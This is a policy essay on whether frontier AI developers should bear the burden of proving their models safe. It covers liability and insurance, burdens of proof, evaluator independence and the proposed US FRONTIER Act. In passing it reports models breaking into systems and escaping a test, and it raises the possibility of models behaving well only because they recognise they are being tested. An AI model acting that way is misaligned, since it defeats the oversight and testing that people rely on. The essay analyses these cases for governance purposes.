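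In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes making the state the insurer of last resort. Every developer would have to buy government insurance against the risks that private insurers cannot take on, for a fee that reflects how dangerous its work is. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. It would spend the fees on safety research. Because developers pay in advance, the scheme can charge them for the risk of extinction, which neither a court nor a private insurer can do.

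The fee would be only as accurate as the survey. Since experts' estimates of extreme AI risks can differ a hundredfold, the fee in the example might be $100 million or $10 billion. The developer would not take the precaution if the fee were $100 million. A $10 billion fee might drive it out of business if it could not convince the government that the precaution worked.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for public involvement. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers made clear they would not fully cover nuclear plants at a price operators could afford. Each operator buys as much private insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes, which gives each a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at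 that amount.

As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap limits what operators pay but not how much harm an accident can do. If AI developers had the same cap, the expected loss in the example would fall from $100 million to $16 million, and the precaution would be even less attractive to them. In nuclear power, the cap is not reckless, because a regulator must license a reactor before it operates. The nuclear industry is therefore a poor example of insurance replacing proof of safety, since it has both.

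Allen doubts that the scheme would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial nuclear reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. Trout is more optimistic. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for strict but limited liability with compulsory insurance, which would give insurers a reason to study the risks and monitor developers. However, Trout does not regard this as a substitute for regulation. Kierans and colleagues suggest capping liability for developers that obtain safety certification. This would reward developers for producing evidence of safety, but those that declined certification could still proceed.

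Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear plant operators. How strict this would be depends on how much cover the law required. If it required enough for a trillion-dollar disaster and no insurer would sell that much, the requirement would amount to a ban. If an insurer would sell it only after a developer had shown that the risk was tiny, the developer would still have to prove safety before release, but to an insurer instead of a regulator.

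### The dispute in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have moved the law in the opposite direction by shielding frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or caused by a model acting by itself in ways that would be criminal for a person. A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*.

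The bill would have removed liability for the largest harms, where developers already have the least incentive to take care. A developer whose negligence led its model to cause $900 million in damage would have had to pay, but could have owed nothing if the damage had been $1.1 billion. In the trillion-dollar example, the expected loss for a developer that was careless but not reckless would fall from $100 million to zero.

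OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that intent or recklessness was an unusually low standard for highly dangerous activities.

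In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444 and had not addressed it when testifying for the rest of the bill. Transformer reported that the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill never left committee, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

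OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which became the state's disclosure law when the governor signed it in July. Its disclosure rules take effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires outside audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. But CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that legislators amended the bill to make clear that it creates no civil liability. The law therefore left victims with whatever claims they already had.

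### Where liability is enough

Liability works reasonably well for harms that victims can trace to a developer and the developer can afford to compensate, such as copyright infringement, defamation and many individual injuries. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the company had to pay the rest. For harms on this scale, making developers disclose what they know would help victims win valid claims, and requiring proof of safety before release would add little.

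Liability fails for catastrophic harm, and the proposed fixes all require a court, an insurer or the state to estimate the risk before a disaster happens. Whoever makes that estimate faces much the same uncertainty as a regulator deciding whether to allow a model. One advantage of a fee over a yes-or-no decision is that it can rise with the estimated danger and still let a developer go ahead if the benefits are large enough.

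The judgment-proof problem is a strong argument for some control before release, but a government could do this by charging a fee, requiring specific safeguards or blocking models it can show are dangerous. Advocates also need the argument from irreversible harm to justify holding back every model whose safety is in doubt.

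## Should the developer supply the evidence because it knows its systems best?

Courts, insurers and regulators need evidence to judge how dangerous a model is, and the company that built the model has most of it. The developer knows which data it used and how it trained the model. It has the results of its own tests, records of incidents and near misses, and newer models that nobody outside the company has tried. An outsider can usually only query the released model and read what the company publishes.

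METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to check the conclusions without that evidence. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

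Even thorough testing of a finished model cannot provide some of the evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it uses it.

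Advocates conclude that the developer should supply the evidence because it knows its systems best, although Shavell counted that knowledge in favour of liability. The case for this requirement depends on what the evidence would cost each side to produce, and on what the developer would otherwise keep to itself or never find out.

### The cheapest source of evidence

Courts often put the burden of production on the party that can produce evidence on a question most cheaply, known as the least-cost evidence producer. For example, when the US tax authority takes someone to court over unpaid tax, the taxpayer generally has to produce the evidence because they have better access to it.

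In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), Hay and Spier worked out when this saves money. They use "burden of proof" to mean only the burden of production. In their model both sides already know what the evidence would show, and the only question is who pays to present it.

If the developer has to show that its model is safe, it pays for evidence only when the model is safe, because evidence about a dangerous model would hurt its case. The regulator spends nothing either way. If the regulator has to show danger instead, it pays for evidence only when the model is dangerous, and the developer spends nothing.

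Let *s* be the share of models that are safe, *D* the developer's cost of showing safety and *R* the regulator's cost of showing danger. Burdening the developer is cheaper if

*s* × *D* < (1 − *s*) × *R*

Suppose 95% of models are safe, a developer can show that a safe model is safe for $20 million, and a regulator can show that a dangerous one is dangerous for $500 million because it has to build its own laboratory and learn how the model works. Putting the burden of proof on the developer then costs an average of 0.95 × $20 million = $19 million per model, and putting it on the regulator costs 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million. If the regulator could show danger for $200 million, putting the burden on it would cost only $10 million per model, so the burden should move to the regulator even though its evidence would still cost ten times as much as the developer's.

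The break-even point depends heavily on how common dangerous models are:

| Share of models that are safe | Regulator's cost above which the developer should bear the burden |
|---|---|
| 80% | $80 million |
| 95% | $380 million |
| 99% | $1.98 billion |

A critic who thinks nearly all models are harmless can accept the least-cost principle and still want the regulator to produce the evidence, which is awkward for advocates.

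However, a real regulator doesn't know in advance which models are dangerous, so it can't save money by investigating only those. Hay and Spier likewise treat a court that gathers its own evidence as paying for the search whatever it finds. A regulator that had to investigate every model would spend $200 million per model, compared with $19 million if the developer bore the burden. Even if the developer didn't know the answer either and had to test every model, it would spend only $20 million per model. Assuming that both sides know the evidence therefore leaves out most of the developer's advantage.

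A regulator could do better by shifting the burden of proof to developers only for suspicious models. Suppose a cheap early test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so about 30% of flagged models are dangerous. For flagged models, putting the burden on the developer costs about $14 million under the original formula, and putting it on the regulator costs about $59 million, even if the regulator can show danger for $200 million. Only about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous, so the regulator should keep the burden for those.

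Courts already shift the burden in a similar way. If a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, the surgeon has to produce evidence that they were careful, because careful surgeons almost never do that. The AI equivalent is to demand full evidence only from developers whose models show a warning sign, such as unusual skill in biology.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Hay and Spier by asking which rule gives people the strongest incentive to behave well before any dispute begins. When the dispute is about how one party behaved, that rule puts the burden of proof on the other party. On that view, a regulator should have to show that a developer was careless. The result applies best to conduct, such as whether the company guarded its model against theft. It applies less clearly to what a model can do, since a developer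 may not have intended or even noticed a dangerous ability.

### Reasons not to look

Hay and Spier assume that the evidence exists. A developer that never runs the test has nothing to present or conceal.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that American environmental law discourages companies from studying the harm they cause. A factory that studies its own pollution may learn something that leads to fines, lawsuits or stricter rules, and regulators are unlikely to reward it for the information. Not looking is usually legal, because most environmental laws don't require the research. Pesticides are one exception, since manufacturers must run set toxicity tests to get or keep them on the market. Wagner also finds that when the stakes are high, companies spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

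A government power to block dangerous models would create the same problem if developers had no duty to test. The regulator could use any alarming result in a developer's files as evidence, so a developer that wanted to release its model would have a reason not to test it. A duty to run specified tests removes that choice. Wagner also proposes penalties for concealing health and safety information and public money for government research, so that knowledge doesn't depend entirely on the companies.

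AI developers have not behaved as badly as this argument predicts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The companies disclosed this and added stronger safeguards. But they faced little risk that a regulator would block their models because of these findings. If a law gave regulators that power, developers would have a new reason to test less, unless the law specified what they had to test.

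### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller may disclose bad news even if no law requires it. Suppose five developers each know the chance that their own model will cause a serious accident, and these chances are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If they all say nothing, a regulator assumes the average, 3%. The developers at 1% and 2% can do better by disclosing their results. The regulator then knows that the three silent developers average 4%, so the developer at 3% discloses too. The developer at 4% then discloses for the same reason, and the regulator can work out that the last one is at 5%.

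Similarly, in Hay and Spier's model, if a court knows that a company could have introduced perfectly reliable evidence of its care but chose not to, the court can conclude that the company was careless.

If this worked for AI, a duty to disclose would hardly be necessary. But it works only if the regulator knows that the developer has the evidence and developers have no innocent reason to keep quiet. A silent AI developer may not have run the test, or it may be protecting a trade secret. METR's readers can't tell from Anthropic's redactions whether the missing evidence is alarming or merely useful to competitors. A duty to test would make silence more informative, since a developer could no longer say that it had no results. Letting an inspector see confidential results would remove trade secrets as a reason for silence.

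### Bluffing

Suppose a developer knows that its model is unsafe. It may still take the test in the hope of passing by luck.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, showed that a regulator can deter every such applicant by keeping the test's false-pass rate, the chance that a bad product passes, no higher than the cost of the test divided by the reward for passing. Suppose testing costs the developer $100 million and approval is worth $10 billion. At a false-pass rate of 5%, a developer with an unsafe model would gain an average of 0.05 × $10 billion − $100 million = $400 million by applying. Applying would lose money on average only if the rate were below 1%, or below 0.1% if approval were worth $100 billion.

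Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, applied the idea to simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration. They calculated what a company could expect to gain by submitting a drug it knows to be useless, if the trials cost $50 million:

| Evidence required | Chance that a useless drug passes | Gain if approval is worth $1 billion | Gain if worth $10 billion | Gain if worth $100 billion |
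|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One strict trial | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

A standard strict enough for an ordinary drug can therefore be too lenient for a very profitable one. The most valuable AI models may be worth more than any drug, so they would need unusually strict tests.

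The developer also has to pay for the testing. If the government paid, a developer with a bad product would have nothing to lose by applying, since it might pass by luck. This reason for making developers pay holds even if they don't know how to test more cheaply than others. They can pay for a test without running it or choosing who does.

A developer might also keep testing until it gets a good result. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 1% of the time, the model has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) solves this with a running score that works like a gambler's bankroll. The score starts at 1, and each new result is a bet against the claim that the product is bad. If the product is bad, the bets are no better than fair, so the chance that the score ever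 reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the company keeps testing. For AI, a regulator could require a score of 100 and let the developer stop testing whenever it liked.

The method works only if every result counts towards the score, including the failures. Bates and colleagues also assume that the company knows whether its product is good, though they concede that drug companies seldom know this for certain. AI developers often don't know whether their models are safe either, and the test does little to deter a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. The false-pass rate of an AI safety test is also hard to determine. A drug trial's rate follows from the statistics of comparing random groups of patients, but an AI model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

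### The most interested witness

The developer knows the most about its model, but it also gains the most from a favourable verdict. Hay and Spier avoid this difficulty by assuming that a court sees either all the evidence or none of it. Their justification is that if one side presents a misleading selection, the other will supply the rest. A regulator can't supply the missing evidence if it is on the developer's computers. The developer could run fifty tests and report only the ten most favourable results without saying anything false.

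The usual answer is to use independent evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's models or review its risk assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents them as a protection against the company's blind spots. But the developer generally chooses the evaluators and decides what they can see, and it may control what they publish. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report (METR, 2026). METR did get useful access, including to a version without the usual guardrails and to the model's unedited reasoning, and it told readers about the approval.

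A law could require independent evaluation without changing the incentives much. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

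A simple calculation supports Bullock's worry. Suppose the cheapest auditor charges $10 million and passes 10% of unsafe models. A developer that would gain $10 billion if its unsafe model passed could expect to net $990 million by hiring that auditor. Competition among auditors would have both lowered the cost of the test and raised the false-pass rate, and each change makes bluffing more attractive. Licensing evaluators would help, as would having the regulator assign them and the developer pay them.

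### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

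Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's reports, but METR can disclose the redactions and whether the findings depend on the missing material. METR is also free to disagree with Anthropic, and has done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

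Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside from an audit. A bank supervisor, unlike METR, has legal authority and doesn't need the bank's permission to stay. METR's public disagreement is evidence that it can act independently, but it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke its access.

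OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September it published the areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce got six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

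A six-person Apollo team got four months to investigate whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Its access has set limits, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain those limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

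NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. The weakness of a voluntary arrangement is that the company can decide how much the evaluators find out, and an evaluator that objects can do little except say so in public or leave.

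### Where governments know more

Others know more than the developer about some questions. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon depends partly on what the model can explain, which its developer can test, but also on which steps in building the weapon are hardest and who is trying to build it. Governments classify much of what they know about this, so a developer may be unable to tell whether an answer is harmless or supplies a missing step.

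If the burden of proof should fall on whoever can most easily produce the evidence, it can be split between the developer and the government. Courts assign the burden issue by issue, and a regulator could do the same. The developer would supply the model, its test results and details of its safeguards, and government specialists would test the model against classified information. Requiring the developer to show on its own that its model could not help someone build a nuclear weapon would put the burden on the party with less of the relevant evidence.

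### When nobody knows

The developer's knowledge is a good reason to require it to run tests, pay for them and hand over the results, except where the government knows more. California's disclosure law already follows this reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on developers, which hold much of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and as letting government bodies verify what they say.

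The developer's knowledge of its systems is a stronger reason to make it supply the evidence than to make it lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Hay and Spier stress that who must present evidence is logically independent of how sure the court has to be. A regulator could require a developer to hand over everything it knows and still let the model go ahead unless the evidence showed danger.

The burden of persuasion affects how much a developer chooses to reveal. Suppose Apollo can't reach a conclusion because OpenAI restricted its access. The restriction would protect OpenAI if regulators had to show that a model was dangerous before blocking it, but if a model had to wait while its safety was in doubt, OpenAI would have a reason to let Apollo see more. This is the best argument for placing the burden of persuasion on developers because they know their systems best, but a narrower rule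 would have much the same effect. It would let regulators hold back a model only if its developer had failed to run a required test or had withheld evidence that it could have shown to an inspector in confidence.

The argument from superior knowledge fails when a developer has run every required test, opened its files to the regulator and still can't say whether its model is safe. The regulator then knows everything important that the developer knows, so the developer's knowledge is no longer a reason to rule against it when the evidence is inconclusive. An advocate who still wants to stop the developer from proceeding has to argue from the size and permanence of the possible harm.

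## Can a regulator show that a model is dangerous before anyone is harmed?

Under a power to block, a model of doubtful safety goes ahead unless the regulator can show that it is dangerous. Advocates of requiring proof of safety object that the regulator may be unable to do this until the model has hurt somebody. This is the proof-of-harm trap, in which a regulator may act only on evidence of danger that it cannot obtain until harm occurs. It has four parts:

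1. The regulator may stop a model only if it has evidence that the model is dangerous.
2. That evidence has to come from testing the model or from harm it has already done.
3. Thorough testing requires access to the model and the company's records, and the developer controls both.
4. The law gives the regulator that access only if it already has evidence of danger.

The trap would rule out even the cheap early test for suspicious models described earlier. If 5% of new models are dangerous, the regulator can only put the chance that an untested model is dangerous at 5%. If the law let it order the test only when that chance was at least 20%, it could never order the test and would have to wait for an accident.

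### The original US chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put American regulators in a similar position. The Environmental Protection Agency could make companies test a chemical already on the market only if existing data were inadequate and the agency found either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. The agency also had to issue a formal rule each time it required tests, which could take years.

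*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. The EPA had used the Toxic Substances Control Act to ban or limit only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. These figures understate what regulators knew, because companies voluntarily supplied data on many widely used chemicals.

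A company had to notify the agency 90 days before making a new chemical, but didn't have to test it first. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could generally go ahead. Only about 15% of the notices included any health or safety test data.

Asbestos shows that evidence of harm may not be enough to sustain a ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which was already known to cause cancer, and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate.

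Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The agency can now order tests without first finding a risk, and it must reach a decision on each new chemical before a company makes it. But the agency still has to find that an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk before restricting it, so companies don't have to prove that existing chemicals are safe.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and more than 100 other experts, describes a related problem called the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for better evidence may leave the public exposed.

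The proof-of-harm trap makes the dilemma worse for a government that waits for better evidence, because a regulator that cannot test models may know little more after a year than it did at the start.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy should rest on evidence, but argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. A lack of evidence about a new kind of catastrophe may therefore reflect the limits of what researchers could study. The paper also points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

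"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. It does not conclude that developers should have to prove safety. Its 15 goals include registration of models, independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and nearly all of them fall under a duty to test and disclose. The paper makes a good case against demanding proof of danger before requiring tests, because the tests are how a government would find out whether a model is dangerous. Stopping a model is a far greater burden than testing it, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before stopping one.

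### What the American proposals would require

Five American proposals from 2026 differ in who would have to show what. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework in June. The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and in October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill but had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

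| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, either directly or through a court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
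| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for harm |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not settled |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Not applicable |

None of these is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. The senators were close to proposing their bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a summary of a Punchbowl report by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Anthropic wanted to require developers to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

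OpenAI's blueprint would give the government evidence but no way to act on it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If the evaluation missed a deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on whether the centre could keep up, and that the blueprint does not define the "severe risk" evaluators are supposed to look for. The old rule for new chemicals also favoured the developer when a deadline passed, but it let the chemicals agency object before then.

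In its framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports.

One of several options Anthropic offers lawmakers would let an agency prohibit further releases if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or given the evaluator too little time or access. In those cases, the agency would not have to show that the model was dangerous. If the evaluation was adequate, the agency could act only if the developer or evaluator had found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

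Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would work poorly for risks involving nuclear or biological weapons. Government specialists might know from classified information that a model was dangerous but be unable to stop it because the evaluator had missed the danger.

Anthropic's October draft bill would require the government to show much more before it could block a model. The company told Bloomberg that the bill represents the proposals in its framework, but the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of the harms in the table, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A missing evaluation would therefore not be enough. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's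 control, as Stanciuc reports.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

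Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended a meaningful standard for blocking a model because the power to do so is substantial and open to abuse. Cimino agreed that the standard should not be so high that nobody uses the power, and compared the process to urgent court orders over chemicals or workplace dangers. Anthropic promised to revise the bill's restrictions on state laws, but Cimino offered only to keep discussing the standard.

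Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should halt the model first and argue about it afterwards. Mowshowitz adds that even in workplace safety, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice. Mowshowitz also notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. In that case, the department would have to prove its case in court with evidence that the evaluator had collected.

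### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report at least every six months. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

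The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a "preliminary determination", before making a full finding. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, or it could cover only part of what the model does, such as answering questions about biology. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this in an emergency.

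If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill does not define that phrase. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and a new one every 90 days. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

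The government therefore bears the burden of persuasion under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, but it is much lighter under the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could keep selling its model while the department tried to convince a judge, unless the judge ordered a temporary halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would be off the market while the developer challenged the order.

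The Secretary could still struggle to show that a smaller company's model is dangerous. A start-up that trained a frontier model but fell below the revenue or spending threshold would not need a licensed evaluator. The Secretary could suspend its model, but might have little evidence for doing so beyond what the company had reported.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer is ready to release a model, and an evaluator wants to know whether it helps people without scientific training make a biological weapon. The evaluator gives 80 volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills. Four of the 40 who work without the model succeed, compared with eight of the 40 who use it.

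The model seems to double the success rate, but chance could easily produce a difference this small, and the results are also consistent with a model that more than triples the rate. The evaluator would need about 200 volunteers in each group to detect a doubling reliably, and this larger trial would take three months.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The developer's lawyers would say the trial was inconclusive and nobody was known to be planning an attack. If the judge applied the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", the department would probably lose. The developer could then release the model immediately, and the larger trial might show three months later that releasing it had been a mistake.

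Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model on a preliminary determination. The developer might avoid this by blocking the model from answering biology questions until the larger trial was finished. If the developer challenged the order instead, it could apply for a hearing on day 10 and wait until day 40 for a decision. The Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order, which would last long enough for the larger trial to finish. If the Secretary decided the first trial was too weak to support a written finding, the suspension would end on day 45, with the larger trial only half done.

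Under a rule requiring proof of safety, the developer would have to wait from the start, without any official having to act, and would have to pay for the larger trial or add safeguards. Even if both groups did equally well, with 20 of the 200 volunteers in each succeeding, the evaluator could not rule out that the model raised the success rate by five percentage points. The regulator would have to decide how much help from the model was acceptable, or the model might never pass.

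### Evidence without harm

Critics of the trap argument can point out that regulators already have evidence of danger before any disaster. An evaluator can find that a model is able to plan a cyberattack without letting it carry one out. A near miss, such as a model's escape from a test in July, also reveals a danger with much less harm than a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.

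Politicians have acted on such evidence. According to LawAI, Trahan supported the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act because of the hacking abilities Anthropic had announced in its Mythos model. CFO Dive reports that Trahan called for hearings and progress on the bill after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

According to the Cato Institute, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier in 2026 without any public explanation, and Anthropic blocked all users' access to both models. This shows that the US government can stop a model without waiting for harm, but that it may do so without showing anyone its evidence. The FRONTIER Act would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through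 the bill's own procedure.

The critics' argument is even stronger if the law requires proof of risk rather than proof of harm, as the FRONTIER Act does. Police can clear a railway station because an unattended bag might contain a bomb, without showing that it does. Similarly, a 30% chance that a model gives serious help with biological weapons could itself be what the bill calls a "foreseeable and material risk". An inconclusive trial might then be good evidence of risk, even though it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

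However, tests reveal only the dangers that someone thought to look for, and a near miss may not show that a catastrophe is possible. If a model breaks into one company's systems, that shows it can evade control, but the Secretary would still have to explain how it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

### What counts as imminent

Advocates of requiring proof of safety also reply that a test of a model's abilities seldom shows that a disaster is imminent. Suppose a test proves that a model could guide a small group through making a pathogen, but the work would take two years. On the day of release nobody has started, so no attack is imminent in the ordinary sense. Once a group has started, the police may not know about it. A regulator that had to show that an attack was imminent could therefore have no power to act, even if it was certain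 of what the model could do.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the attack might come years later. But almost any risk from a finished model exists now, so a developer could object that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless. Courts usually try to give every word in a law some effect. Since 2024 federal courts have also had to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to the agency, so the Secretary could not count on winning this argument.

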